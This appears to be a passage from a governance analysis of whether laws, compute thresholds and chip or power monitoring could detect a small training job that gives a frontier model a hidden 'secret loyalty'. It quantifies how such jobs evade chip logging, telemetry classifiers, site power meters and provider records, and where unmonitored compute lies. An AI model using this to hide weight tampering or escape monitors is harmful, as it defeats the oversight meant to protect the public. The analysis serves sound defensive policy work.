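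Most incident reporting duties apply only after harm has occurred. Mishcon de Reya's *Article 55* reproduces the EU duty to report serious incidents without undue delay, and the AI Act defines such incidents by their consequences, such as death or the disruption of critical infrastructure. In California, an unauthorised modification of a frontier model's weights is reportable only if it results in death or bodily injury, and a chief executive could argue that the modification was authorised. California separately requires a report if a model deceives its developer to subvert controls in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk. That might cover a model with a well-hidden loyalty, but someone would have to detect the deception before it could be reported.

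California's definition of catastrophic risk also fits some loyalties poorly. It requires a risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. An analysis of the bill for the California State Assembly lists the conduct that can qualify: expert-level help with weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks or serious crimes without meaningful human oversight, and evading the control of the developer or user. A model that gave thousands of officials advice slightly favourable to one executive could do serious political damage without meeting this definition.

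An independent audit could involve someone who does not answer to the company's leadership. SB 53 originally required such audits from 2030, but late amendments removed the requirement, according to an analysis published by the California Legislature.

Internal security duties are well suited to the risk of a rogue engineer. The EU requires adequate cybersecurity for systemic-risk models, and its voluntary code of practice lists insiders among the threats to guard against. California requires large developers to describe how they protect unreleased weights from unauthorised modification, including by people inside the company. These duties apply to training jobs of any size, but they offer much less protection against leaders who can authorise the modification themselves.

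Whistleblower protection is the legal duty most useful against a company's leaders, because they would probably need helpers, who could report them. SB 53 protects employees who report catastrophic dangers or breaches of the act, but only if their work involves assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. An engineer who prepares training data may not qualify, which would leave only California's general whistleblower law, which protects people who reasonably believe that somebody has broken the law. The EU's Whistleblower Directive covers breaches of the AI Act and protects a wider range of workers. In both places, employees have to realise that the training job is something to report, and someone who handles only a file of innocuous-looking conversations may not.

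Premise 2 therefore needs to be narrower. In the EU, rules keyed to large runs do apply to the job, because the developer's continuing duties cover the altered model. An executive who hid the change would risk exposing the company to fines, and a potential whistleblower would have a definite breach to report. But none of these laws requires developers to report a small change to the weights in itself, or to run new tests after every change. The premise still holds as far as detection is concerned, because each duty depends on someone inside the company choosing to disclose the change or on someone else finding it by other means.

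### When the filter selects the wrong models

The defenders' answer also assumes that the threshold has selected the right models. The computer scientist Sara Hooker disputed this in *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024). In a passage that Pistillo and Villalobos quote, she observes that many techniques greatly improve a model's performance without increasing its training compute, so thresholds do not account for them. *Beyond Training* summarizes her as arguing that the relationship between training compute and risk is unstable and that more compute does not always bring more risk.

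Letting a model use more computing to answer each question can partly substitute for training. *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (Ord, 2025) gives the example of a model trained with 10^24 FLOP, which might perform like one trained with 10^27 if it used 10,000 times as much computing per answer. Counting this extra computing toward the threshold would be awkward, because the total would then depend on how people used the model as well as how the developer trained it.

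Hooker criticizes how compute thresholds select models, whereas the claim about small jobs is about detecting later changes to a model. The two problems reinforce each other because the developer of a capable model that falls below the threshold has none of the extra duties that could cover a later change. A secret loyalty in that model could matter as much as one in a model above the threshold. The EU can correct such a mistake by designating the model. California's law is less flexible because the amendments that removed audits also excluded models below the compute threshold.

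### Proposals to close the gap

Pistillo and Villalobos propose counting fine-tuning towards a model's total once it exceeds 15% of the original training compute. They were worried that a developer might train a model to just below the threshold and then improve it through extensive fine-tuning. To find the point at which this becomes disguised retraining, they looked for the smallest increase in compute that would reliably improve the model. Using data from *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022), they put the random variation in a model's loss, a measure of its prediction error, at about 1%. They therefore required a 2% improvement. On their reading of the scaling law, loss falls with compute to the power of 0.15, so the required increase is

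0.98^(−1/0.15) ≈ 1.144,

or 14.4%, which they rounded up.

The proposal suits its purpose but would do nothing about secret loyalties. It deliberately excludes ordinary fine-tuning because one public repository held more than 80,000 modified versions of Meta's Llama models at the end of 2024, far too many for a regulator to follow. Even all of DeepSeek-R1's reported post-training, at about 5.5% of the pretraining compute, would fall below the 15% threshold.

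In 2025, the technical governance team of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research organisation that wants to halt the development of superintelligent AI, published a stricter draft treaty. It would cap training at 10^24 FLOP and post-training at 10^23 FLOP. The post-training cap would apply however much computing went into the original model, but it is still 2,800 times the size of the example job. The hundred RL runs considered earlier total 8 × 10^22 FLOP, so they would also fit under the cap, even if an inspector treated them as a single run.

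An overseer could instead lower the threshold enough to cover the example job. *Attention Is All You Need*, the 2017 paper that introduced the Transformer design behind today's language models, reported using 2.3 × 10^19 FLOP to train its biggest model, only slightly less than the example job uses. Anyone could match the example job's computing by renting chips for about $50. Fine-tuning an 8-billion-parameter model would reach the lowered threshold after 750 million tokens.

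The burden inside a large company would be much greater. Suppose a developer uses 10,000 chips for experiments and post-training, and an average job occupies eight of them for a day. That makes 1,250 reportable jobs a day, or about 456,000 a year. If a reviewer spent an hour on each, the company would need roughly 250 full-time reviewers. The job size is a guess, and a company that ran fewer, larger jobs would have fewer to report. But an hour is also very little time to work out what a model would learn from tens of thousands of conversations.

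The lower threshold would also be easy to avoid, and below a certain point, lowering it further mainly produces more paperwork. Fine-tuning the example model on 6,000 examples of the same length, as many as in the GPT-4o experiment, would use only a tenth as much computing. Poisoned documents added to a run that was already planned would need no separate job.

A better rule would ignore the size of training jobs and require a declaration whenever the weights of a deployed model change. A company may run hundreds of thousands of jobs a year, but it releases far fewer models. Ten deployed models with weekly updates would produce 520 declarations a year. The lower threshold would produce more than twice that many in a day. An overseer could ask for new tests after each change and give more attention to changes with an unusual history.

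The duty would need careful wording to cover LoRA add-ons, even though they leave the original weights unchanged, and compressed copies that a company prepares for cheaper use. It would also have to cover models that the company uses only internally, since a loyal model that helps to build its successors could be more dangerous than one that customers use. Changes to a system prompt would need a separate rule because this duty would not cover them.

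This duty would meet the standard for refuting premise 2, because it would apply to any change, however small. It would not on its own stop a determined executive, who could declare a new version as a routine improvement, or declare one set of weights and serve another. The declaration would still help investigators by recording a date and a version, and it would be easier to prove that a declaration was false than to prove a vague failure to manage risk.

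### What companies promised in 2026

Voluntary commitments can go beyond the law, and some recent ones concern training directly. In 2026, OpenAI called for developers to make safety cases before they continue frontier RL runs. A safety case is a structured, evidence-backed argument that a system is safe enough for a particular purpose. It puts the burden of proof on the developer, whereas a compute threshold only sets the point at which the developer's duties begin.

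However, the proposal is aimed at frontier runs, and neither the example job nor the example RL run resembles one. A thorough safety case might reveal earlier tampering if the company had to establish where the starting checkpoint came from and what had happened to it since. It would not reveal a change made after the large run finished. The company would also write its own safety case, so the case would offer little protection against the company's leaders unless someone independent could challenge the evidence.

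On 29 September 2026, President Trump and six companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, signed a White House accord on advanced AI. The Associated Press reported that it covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. None of these depends on the size of a training run. A board committee is one of the few bodies inside a company with authority over its chief executive. The external auditor would fill a role that California's legislators removed from SB 53. But the accord is voluntary and nobody can enforce it in court. Its value against secret loyalties would depend on whether the auditor could examine changes to the weights, and whether the auditor or the company chose which changes to examine.

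California's SB 53 can make such promises binding. Large developers must follow their published frameworks, and the state can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation if they do not. A large developer that promised in its framework to declare and re-test every change to deployed weights would therefore be legally required to do so, although the statute does not otherwise require it. The developer could later withdraw the promise, but SB 53 requires a developer that materially changes its framework to publish the new version and its reasons within 30 days.

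## Whether monitoring of chips can notice a small job

Premise 3 of the claim is that monitoring of chips cannot pick out a small job, or that the job can run on chips that the overseer does not count. To refute the first part, an instrument must register a job of about 25 chip-hours, and someone must then tell that job apart from the work the company is allowed to do. Researchers designed most of the proposed instruments to find runs hundreds of thousands of times larger. Some have turned out to be sensitive enough for small jobs too, but telling one training job from another is harder.

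### Logging weights and sampling chips

*What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023) proposes that chips keep a record of the models they train. At random moments, a chip's firmware (its built-in control software) would pause the chip and copy the part of the model's weights held in its memory. It would then compute a hash of the copy, a short code that changes if the weights change, and store the hash where the owner cannot alter it. Inspectors would later check a random sample of chips for tampering and read their hashes. For each hash, the company would have to provide a record of the training run, including the data and settings, and show that this run produces the hashed weights.

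The scheme relies on the fact that a large run leaves traces on thousands of chips. Suppose a run occupies a share q of the chips for T days, and each chip saves f snapshots a day on average. If inspectors sample s chips, the chance that at least one holds a snapshot from the run is

1 − (1 − q × (1 − e^(−fT)))^s.

In Shavit's worked example, each chip saves one snapshot every ten days on average, so about 95% of chips have saved at least one after 30 days. If a month-long run used 20,000 of the 100,000 chips at a site, inspectors who sampled 1,000 chips would almost certainly detect it, and those who sampled only 20 would detect it more than 98% of the time. Shavit estimates that about 232 inspectors could find any run of 10^25 FLOP among 10 million chips worldwide within 30 days of its end, with 90% probability. For comparison, the International Atomic Energy Agency had 280 inspectors in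 2021.

The example job occupies eight chips for about three hours, or roughly one chip-day. At Shavit's rate, one chip-day produces only 0.1 snapshots on average, so the job would probably leave no log entry. Inspectors sampling 1,000 of the 100,000 chips would have about a 0.1% chance of finding one, compared with about 8% if all eight chips had kept an entry. If inspectors instead saw what 1,000 randomly chosen chips were doing at one random moment each, they would have a 0.03% chance of seeing the job, which takes up 24 of the month's 72 million chip-hours.

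| What inspectors see at a site with 100,000 chips over 30 days | Run on 20,000 chips | Example job |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 chips, each with an entry from every job it ran | Almost certain | 8% |
| 1,000 chips, each with one snapshot every ten days on average | Almost certain | 0.1% |
| 1,000 random chip-moments | Almost certain | 0.03% |

The campaign of a hundred RL runs would be much easier to find. It takes about 2,300 chip-days and would leave about 230 snapshots. If the insider spread the work over many chips within the month, inspectors who sampled 1,000 chips would have about a 90% chance of finding at least one of those snapshots.

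More thorough logging could also make the example job visible. Shavit considers having each chip sign its hashes and send them to a server that the overseer trusts, which would give the overseer every entry instead of a 1% sample. If each chip then saved a snapshot about every ten hours, the example job would have a 90% chance of leaving at least one entry. But snapshots slow down training, because the other chips in a run may have to wait for the one that has paused. Someone with unlimited physical access to a chip can also undermine its security features, so Shavit doubts that remote reports would be enough against a well-resourced opponent and includes physical inspection in the scheme.

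Even if inspectors found an entry from the example job, it would not show that anyone had broken a rule about size. Shavit treats snapshots taken before a run passes the size limit as not incriminating, because the company could have stopped there. As with the legal thresholds, a finished model may already have passed the limit with permission. The company would still have to explain where the weights came from, which could be valuable, but only if the inspectors cared about the job's content as well as its size.

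Shavit says that the framework does not apply to small-scale training, and acknowledges that people could use fine-tuning to do substantial harm. The objection to extending it to small jobs is that full enforcement would mean policing what individuals do on their own computers. That objection is much weaker for a large AI company, whose chips would already be under inspection.

### Telling training from inference

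Other instruments are designed to detect training while it happens. They rely on the fact that training, unlike inference, works backwards through the model and then updates the weights. The update depends more on the speed of the chip's memory than on arithmetic, so power draw briefly changes in a recognisable way.

In *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, Rahman and Tajdari (2026) used nine readings that Nvidia chips report, such as power draw, temperature and memory use. They recorded these once a second during 1,404 runs of 162 tasks on nine models of chip, then trained a classifier to identify the training runs. It was 98.2% accurate and wrongly flagged 3.06% of the other runs. Five seconds of readings were enough for almost the same accuracy.

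Rahman and Tajdari also tested the classifier on twenty kinds of disguised training, each time after training it on the other kinds. The detection rate fell below 90% for five kinds, and was between 43% and 87% for the hardest. However, the classifier recognised at least 99.6% of training that ran on several chips at once, as the example job normally would.

In *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) took measurements from outside the chip, with a probe clamped around the power cables of a single Nvidia H200. They recorded 930 five-second traces, covering 17 language models and 25 tasks unrelated to AI. Their classifier distinguished training, inference and other work with 97% accuracy, even on language models that were not in its training data. When they disguised training in four ways, the classifier caught at least 99% of it in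 three cases. Disguised LoRA jobs were the hardest to recognise in both this study and Rahman and Tajdari's, but Gargiulo and Kulp restored detection to at least 98% with a further test.

Disguising a job also slows it down. The four disguises that Gargiulo and Kulp tried cut training speed by 28% to 69%. A slowdown of that size would add months and a great deal of money to a run on 20,000 chips, but the example job would take 35 to 81 chip-hours instead of 25, which an insider could easily afford. Making evasion expensive is therefore a reasonable way to deter large runs, but it does little to deter small ones.

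Kimpson's sensor, which also measures an H200's supply current, is trained only on permitted work and flags anything different, so Kimpson didn't have to guess how an operator might disguise training. To test the sensor as a continuous monitor, Kimpson alternated training with ordinary inference, in episodes lasting five seconds to four minutes. It detected all 188 episodes that Kimpson scored, with a median delay of three seconds, and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of permitted work.

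These results are impressive for small jobs, but they come from favourable conditions. Kimpson tested one chip running a model with 168 million parameters, about 600 times smaller than the one in the example, and did not adapt the disguises to the detector. Gargiulo and Kulp also used only one chip. Rahman and Tajdari covered a wider range of hardware, but they assumed that the readings had not been falsified.

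That assumption matters most when the suspect owns the chips. The readings pass through software that the operator controls, so a dishonest operator could forge them or replay old ones. *Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance* (Monfared, Ganji and colleagues, 2026) reports that even Nvidia's H100 has no built-in way to seal its usage logs against tampering. The researchers tested an alternative: sending a chip computing puzzles and timing its replies. Slow replies suggest that the chip is busy with something else, but they do not show what it is doing or whether anyone authorised it.

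The risk of forged readings depends on who is hiding the job. A company can use its own telemetry to look for a rogue engineer who has no control over the monitoring software. If the company rents its chips, the compute provider can take the readings, and even the AI company's chief executive may be unable to alter them. If the company owns its data centres, its leaders could order staff to change the readings, so an outside body would need its own sensors. Gargiulo and Kulp note that these require physical access to the hardware and probably continuous monitoring on site.

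### Inference sites and training sites

At a site meant only for inference, a small training job's size does little to hide it, because one minute of a short fine-tuning job gives the same kind of signal as one minute of a year-long run. If the example job ran on eight chips and Kimpson's monitor took its median time to react, the alarm would sound after less than 0.03% of the work. The claim that monitoring cannot pick out the job is therefore doubtful at such a site, if the laboratory results hold up on real hardware and the company does not control the sensors.

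At a site where training is normal work, the same signal does not show whether a job is authorised. The example company above uses 10,000 chips for experiments and post-training, and starts 1,250 training jobs on an average day. If an insider added one more, a perfect classifier would identify all 1,251 as training but would not show which one was unauthorised.

Kimpson tested the monitor with training mixed into the recordings of permitted work. When full fine-tuning made up 7% of the recordings, the monitor flagged none of a separate full fine-tuning run. At a training site, the overseer would have to include training in them on purpose, because training would be part of the permitted work.

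More sensitive instruments would not remove this difficulty. Two fine-tuning jobs on the same model, with the same number of examples of the same length, perform the same operations in the same order and differ only in the numbers involved. *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute* reports that the numbers a chip multiplies can change the energy it uses per operation by a factor of nearly two. But an overseer would need to work out from the power draw what the training examples taught the model, and none of these studies offers a way to do that.

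The overseer could narrow the gap by requiring the company to declare a schedule of the chips and hours for each training job, then using sensors to check that no training took place at other times. This would catch an engineer who used idle chips for an undeclared job, but not an executive who had the job entered as routine fine-tuning. The job would in fact be fine-tuning, so the sensor readings would match the schedule.

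The LessWrong post *There is no need for mutually trusted chips* makes a similar point about international agreements. It argues that checking only a model's total training compute, or the split between training and inference, would probably not be enough to prevent covert AI development, because such coarse figures provide little information about whether a party is following the rules. They provide even less information about a secret loyalty, which need not change either figure noticeably.

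An overseer could make better use of the instruments by requiring companies to keep inference and training at separate sites. A small training job at an inference site would then risk setting off an alarm. To avoid that risk, an insider would have to use a training site, where the company could at least record every job, or find unmonitored chips. Companies would lose some flexibility, since they could no longer switch idle inference chips to training overnight. RL would have to stay at the training sites because it alternates between generating text and updating weights.

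Even under this arrangement, an inference site has to load new weights whenever the company updates its model. Someone could alter those weights at a training site first. The inference chips would then run the altered model without doing any training, so the sensors would have nothing to flag.

### How many alarms an overseer could investigate

Even at an inference site, an overseer needs a detector that almost never raises a false alarm. If Kimpson's rate of one false alarm per chip every 8.8 hours carried over to a site with 10,000 chips, the overseer would receive more than 1,100 false alarms an hour. If each took ten minutes to check, about 190 people would have to be on duty at all times. For the site to average one false alarm a day, each chip could raise only one every 27 years on average.

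The real false-alarm rate could be much higher or lower, because Kimpson's test was short. The chip was idle for 8.35 of the 8.8 hours, and the single false alarm occurred while it was idle. Inference produced no false alarms, but the test included less than half an hour of it, so Kimpson could rule out only rates above about 6.3 an hour. At that upper limit, 10,000 chips would produce about 63,000 false alarms an hour.

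The false-positive rate of Rahman and Tajdari's classifier creates a similar problem. If the classifier wrongly flagged 3.06% of 10,000 chips running inference, about 306 chips would appear to be training at any moment. If eight other chips were running the example job and the classifier flagged all of them, only 2.5% of the flagged chips would actually be training. The overseer could demand stronger evidence before raising an alarm, but would then miss more real training.

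An overseer might avoid most false alarms by investigating only long alarms, or simultaneous alarms on neighbouring chips. The example job would normally trigger alarms on eight chips in the same server for three hours, while Kimpson's one false alarm took up less than 0.1% of the idle time. This approach would work less well if the errors had a common cause, such as a software update that changed how every chip in the building behaved. An operator who knew the rule could also try to avoid triggering it.

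Ordinary changes at the site might cause many false alarms. When Kimpson left one declared kind of inference work out of the recordings, the monitor flagged every reading of it. In another test, when the recordings came from a single session, the monitor flagged 29% of the same inference work on other days. The overseer would need recordings from several sessions, and probably new ones whenever the company introduced a model that used the chips differently. Kimpson also recommends regularly running known training on the chips to check that the monitor still notices it, since a monitor that never raises an alarm may have stopped working.

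An alarm would start an investigation. Kimpson compares it to an anomaly in a nuclear inspection, which obliges inspectors to look further but does not prove a violation. The monitor also flags undeclared work unrelated to AI, and it flagged one run that discarded every weight update and so trained nothing. Investigators at an inference site could ask what had run on the chip and check the answer against its declared work. The same question would not help at a training site, where the true answer would be that the chip was training a model.

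### Measuring power for a whole site

Putting a sensor on every chip would be expensive and intrusive, so some researchers have studied what a single meter on a building's power supply could reveal. In a large training run, thousands of chips compute together, pause to exchange results, and compute again about once a second, so the building's power draw rises and falls in the same rhythm. Kimpson and colleagues developed a method for tracking this rhythm even when it drifts. In simulations where the operator did not try to hide the training, the method detected at least 96% of large runs from five minutes of readings, with a 1% false-alarm rate.

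Hiding a large run from this meter would be difficult. The best of eight hiding strategies concealed training in up to 73% of the five-minute observations, but a full day of readings still exposed at least 87% of such runs. In small experiments, training a model equally well with this strategy took 93% to 267% more compute.

The method was not meant to find small jobs. Kimpson and colleagues included four smaller training runs and four fine-tuning jobs in the background of their simulation, whether or not a large run was present, so the detector had to learn to ignore them. Each fine-tuning job accounted for 1.25% of the computing equipment's peak power. The example job, which uses eight chips out of 10,000, would account for about 0.08%, roughly one-sixteenth as much.

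An overseer could instead try to measure how much work the chips did in total and subtract the work that the company declared. Anything left over would be suspicious, whatever kind of work it was. *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute* examines how precisely a power meter could do this. It starts from a simple relation,

power = energy per operation × operations per second + overhead,

where the overhead includes idle power and cooling. The meter shows only the total. On an Nvidia A100, the energy per operation ranged from about 0.8 to 19.5 picojoules (trillionths of a joule), depending mainly on how precisely the chip represented each number. A given amount of electricity can therefore correspond to very different amounts of computing.

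Checking the number format of the declared work narrows the range, but not by enough. Declared work in the usual 16-bit format still used between 1.10 and 2.19 picojoules per operation, while hidden work could use as little as 0.51. If the declared work uses a share h of the chip's capacity, the uncertainty about energy could conceal work equal to 2.14h + 0.26 of capacity, where 0.26 comes from the uncertain overhead. The chip's spare time sets a separate limit of 2(1 − h), because the chip can run its fastest format at twice the speed of the declared format. The amount that could go undetected is the smaller of these two limits.

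In the worst case, when the declared work uses 42% of capacity, both expressions come to about 116%. The figure exceeds 100% because capacity is measured at the slower speed of the declared format. This is an upper bound, and an operator might not be able to meet all the conditions for it at once. In a test, the researchers hid work equal to 41% of capacity.

With further information, the bound falls to 5.9%. The overseer would have to re-run the declared work on its own chips, observe the monitored chip's clock speed, and know that the chip had a job loaded the whole time. The hidden work would also have to resemble one of two kinds already measured. No method of observing clock speed is ready for use. Without the further information, re-running the declared work would barely help, and the bound would stay at about 100%.

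The example job takes 25 of the 168,000 chip-hours available on 1,000 chips in a week, or about 0.015%. Even the best bound, 5.9%, is nearly 400 times larger. This comparison assumes that the single-chip result holds for a whole site, which the researchers did not establish. The campaign of a hundred RL runs might be detectable if completed in one week, when it would take a third of the site's chip-hours. That is well above 5.9% but below the 41% that the researchers managed to hide. Over six weeks, the campaign would take about 5.5%, which is below even the best bound.

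### Limiting the data and computing behind each output

Another way to police an inference site is to examine what goes in and comes out. In *Verifiable constraints on frontier training via proofs of compartmentalization* (2026), Reuter and colleagues argue that anyone with a model can reproduce one of its answers from the prompt and a modest amount of computing, whereas a newly trained frontier model depends on all its training data and every step of the run. An overseer could therefore limit the data and computing behind each output to a level that allows inference but rules out large training runs. The paper proposes ways to check such limits without requiring the company to reveal confidential information.

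Suppose the overseer allows up to a million tokens of input for each output. A training run on a trillion tokens exceeds this limit by a factor of a million, so the overseer could allow very large exceptions and still catch it. The example job uses 60 million tokens and exceeds the limit by a factor of only 60. Measured in operations instead of tokens, the factor is about 180, because training takes three times as many operations per token as inference.

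The limit would still catch the example job if the overseer could enforce it strictly. But some legitimate work, such as having an AI agent read an entire code repository, needs long inputs, and companies would press for a higher limit or for exceptions. Other tampering jobs are smaller. Fine-tuning on 6,000 examples of 1,000 tokens would use six times the limit. The fixed-trigger backdoor in *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits* took fewer than 1,000 examples, which would stay within the limit if they were the same length.

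These ratios understate the protection in one respect. Each training step needs the weights that the previous step produced. If an operator split a job into pieces that each met the token limit, the altered weights would have to carry over from one piece to the next, and they would count as input because they are not part of the approved model. For a model with 100 billion parameters, the weights alone take up about 200 gigabytes at two bytes each, tens of thousands of times more than a million tokens of text. The margin would be smaller for LoRA, since only the add-on changes.

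To enforce any such limit, an overseer needs a reliable record of the site's traffic. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) describes a device that would sit on every link between a data centre and the outside world and record hashes of everything that passes. The overseer could later use the hashes to check whether data the company handed over was the original, without having read the traffic as it passed. The device would supply only raw evidence, and re-running the work and deciding whether it complied with the rules would be separate tasks.

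*Verifying AI Compute by Bounding Unexplained Information Exfiltration* proposes to isolate the chips and send all their traffic, encrypted, through a gateway the overseer controls. The gateway would record only cryptographic commitments to the traffic, which are codes that bind the company to the data without revealing it. The overseer would pick outputs at random and ask the company to show that permitted computing on the measured inputs predicts those outputs well. Better predictions leave less room to smuggle out the results of undeclared work.

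A small job also requires hiding less data. If an average of 0.1 bits per token remained unexplained at a site that produced a trillion tokens a month, about 12.5 gigabytes of hidden information could leave the site each month. At that rate, the full weights of the example model would take 16 months to get out, but a one-gigabyte LoRA add-on would take less than three days.

These checks would be most directly useful against an insider who secretly replaced the model at an inference site. If the overseer held the hash of the approved weights and could reproduce outputs exactly, it could detect the replacement even if users noticed no difference in the answers. But the checks would not detect altered weights that the company's leaders had gotten approved, because every output would match.

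## Computing capacity that outside overseers do not count

The second half of premise 3 is that a small job can run on chips that the overseer does not count. This could be true even if every instrument in the previous section worked perfectly, because a sensor provides no information about a chip in another building.

An overseer may not know that certain chips exist, or may know about them but have no record of the individual jobs they run. The example job needs eight chips for about three hours. An insider could look for that capacity in four places: idle time on the company's main clusters, its research clusters, chips that belong to another provider or an affiliate, and hardware that is not on any register.

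### Who could know about the job

Even a busy cluster has gaps, such as when one run has finished and the next isn't ready. The scheduler, the software that assigns jobs to chips, would normally record a job that filled such a gap, but finance staff would see no extra cost because the company has already paid for the chips. Long gaps may be rare now. Anthropic's IPO filing describes customer demand that exceeds its computing capacity, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*. But a cluster of 100,000 chips that stood idle 1% of the time would have 24,000 spare chip-hours a day, enough for 960 example jobs.

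On a research cluster, the insider doesn't need a gap and can submit the job like any other experiment. The scheduler records who submitted the job and how long it ran, but the submitter writes the description.

If the job runs on another provider's chips, the developer's scheduler may have no record of it. The provider would bill somebody about $50. Tom's Hardware reports that Anthropic buys short-term computing when demand exceeds its own capacity, so an unfamiliar supplier would not be strange in itself. Affiliates matter most when an AI lab belongs to a larger group. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that Google DeepMind uses slightly under half of Google's computing. Much of the rest goes to cloud customers and to products such as recommender systems. A senior person at such a group might be able to use eight chips from a division unrelated to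 frontier models.

Unregistered hardware is known to the fewest people, perhaps only the seller and whoever installed it. Ansari notes that infrared imaging can reveal an undeclared data centre by its heat, but one server gives off far too little. According to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026), OpenAI used 1.9 gigawatts of data centre capacity at the end of 2025 for the equivalent of about 1.7 million Nvidia H100 chips. At that rate, a server with eight H100s would draw about 9 kilowatts, as much as seven average American homes. A register of large clusters would omit it too. The reporting rule in Executive Order 14110, now revoked, covered clusters capable of more than 10^20 operations a second, which is about 100,000 H100s at their rated speed.

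| Where the job runs | Developer's scheduler | Finance staff | Provider | Regulator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Idle time on main clusters | Records the job | See no extra cost | Sees busy chips, if the company rents them | Relies on the company or provider |
| Research clusters | Records it among many experiments | See only the total cost | Sees busy chips, if the company rents them | Relies on the company or provider |
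| Another provider or an affiliate | May have no record | See a small bill, unless someone else pays | Sees the customer and the chip-hours | Relies on the provider |
| Unregistered hardware | Has no record | See a purchase, if the company paid | Not involved | Has nobody to ask |

### Why one more experiment attracts little attention

AI companies use most of their research and development (R&D) computing for work that never becomes a product. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks trends in AI, estimates that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on R&D computing in 2024 and another $1.8 billion on running models for users. Only about $500 million of the $5 billion paid for the final training runs of released models. The rest paid for experiments, synthetic data and models that OpenAI never released.

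The estimate is approximate. Epoch took the totals from press reports on documents OpenAI had shown investors, which included projections for the last quarter of the year. It then estimated the cost of each released model separately. For GPT-4.5, it assumed that between 40,000 and 100,000 H100s had run for 90 to 165 days.

*Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) found a similar pattern at two much smaller Chinese companies. Final runs took 22.6% of R&D computing costs at MiniMax and 12.3% at Z.ai. They probably account for a larger share of operations performed than of spending, because failed jobs, debugging and waiting between runs make experiments use chips less efficiently.

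That untidiness helps an insider. People would want to know why a final run had changed, because it has a schedule, a dedicated team and an expected result. An experiment can fail after an afternoon, and perhaps nobody will ask what happened to it. At $2 a chip-hour, the $4.5 billion that OpenAI spent on other R&D computing would have bought 2.25 billion chip-hours, enough to run the example job 90 million times. Even the campaign of a hundred RL runs would have cost about $111,000, or one 40,000th of that spending.

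Budgets have grown since then. TechSpot reports that OpenAI's total R&D spending, which covers more than computing, rose from $7.81 billion in 2024 to $19.18 billion in 2025. Tom's Hardware estimates that Anthropic spent at least $5.93 billion on computing for training, research and internal use in the first half of 2026. That is about $33 million a day, so the hundred RL runs would cost as much as five minutes of that spending. None of these newer figures separates final runs from experiments, and the split between the two may have changed.

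People who look only at totals cannot see the job within a large experimental budget. A complete scheduler log has an entry for it, however many experiments the company runs, but a reader has little reason to pick out that entry from the others.

### What a compute provider can see

Outsiders hold more records than the claim suggests. OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of the hardware they use, according to Epoch AI, so other companies can see at least some of what happens on most of their chips.

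According to Ansari, providers already record which chips a customer used, for how long, how the chips were connected, how much power they drew and how much data crossed the network. Providers collect this information for billing, fraud detection and improving their service. Ansari reports that Heim and co-authors, in *Governing Through the Cloud* (2024), rate the use of such records for oversight as "highly feasible". They see providers as record keepers and verifiers, and sometimes as enforcers. Rahman and Tajdari point out that a customer who rents chips cannot easily falsify these records, because the customer controls neither the hardware nor the host machine's operating system.

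Providers could also learn more about who their customers are. Banks must establish who is behind an account, and Ansari describes proposals for a similar duty on providers. A provider would check who ultimately owns the customer, who its key people are and what it wants the chips for. This might expose an executive who rented chips through a shell company. However, the proposals concern customers who want large-scale computing, so they would not apply to someone renting eight chips for an afternoon.

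Without the customer's consent, a provider cannot inspect the training data, the code or the weights. It could tell from its own records that a particular customer had used eight chips for three hours, probably to train a model, and roughly how much data the customer had transferred in and out. It would not know that the model was a copy of one that millions of people use, or whose interests the new version served.

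A provider's records also cover only its own chips. Anthropic has contracts with Amazon, Google, Microsoft, SpaceXAI and several others, so no single provider can see everything it runs. A company that owns its data centres may have no outside provider at all. xAI, now part of SpaceX, mostly uses the group's own Colossus data centres, according to Epoch AI. The group's leaders control the records at those data centres.

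Even a separate provider may not be fully independent. Amazon and Google have invested in Anthropic, and they and Microsoft sell it computing, resell its models and compete with it (Hindustan Times, *Anthropic’s IPO filing opens the books*). SpaceX also rents chips to Anthropic for $1.25 billion a month, and either side can end the agreements with 90 days' notice, according to a SpaceX filing quoted by Willison (2026). An investor might hesitate to report something that would lower the value of its stake. A competitor might be more willing to report it, but the developer would have good reason to show a competitor as little as possible.

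### Runs split across several providers

To stay below a compute threshold, a developer could divide a large run among several providers, each of which would see only a part. Rahman and Tajdari report that Seferis and Fist (2025) argue overseers can detect this. They add that detection depends on each provider reliably recognising training on its own chips. An overseer could then add up one customer's training across all providers. Ansari describes a related proposal by Egan and Heim, in which providers would keep a running total of each customer's chip-hours and issue warnings at set fractions of the legal threshold, without looking at the customer's data or code.

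Classifiers become less accurate when training is spread across providers, and somebody has to combine records from companies that do not normally share them. But the approach is sensible for large runs, because each provider's share is still large. At the chip speed used for the example job, a run of 10^26 FLOP takes about 69 million chip-hours. If a developer divided it equally among 100 providers, each would host about 694,000 chip-hours, almost 28,000 times as much as the example job, and would reach a warning set at 1% of the threshold.

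An insider has no need to split the example job among providers, because it takes only 25 chip-hours and no total would reveal it. Even if an overseer had perfect records from every provider in the world, the job would add just 25 chip-hours to the account of a developer that legitimately uses billions a year. If the insider rented the chips under another name, the records would show a new customer with a $50 bill. The hundred RL runs would total about 56,000 chip-hours, still less than a tenth of the 1% warning.

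### If only 0.1% of the world's computing stayed unmonitored

In Plan A, its proposal for governing advanced AI, the forecasting group AI Futures Project suggests that as little as 0.1% of the world's computing could escape a strict monitoring regime. This is the optimistic end of the group's 80% confidence interval, so it is a generous figure for testing the claim.

Epoch AI estimates that chip designers had sold the equivalent of about 20 million H100s by the end of 2025. *The impending, inescapable deluge of artificial intelligence*, by Satariano, Mozur and colleagues, gives a more recent count of about 20 million chips, not adjusted for speed, and attributes it to Epoch. In either case, 0.1% is about 20,000 chips. The number is probably higher now, since Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reported in November 2026 that computing capacity had grown 2.6 times in a year.

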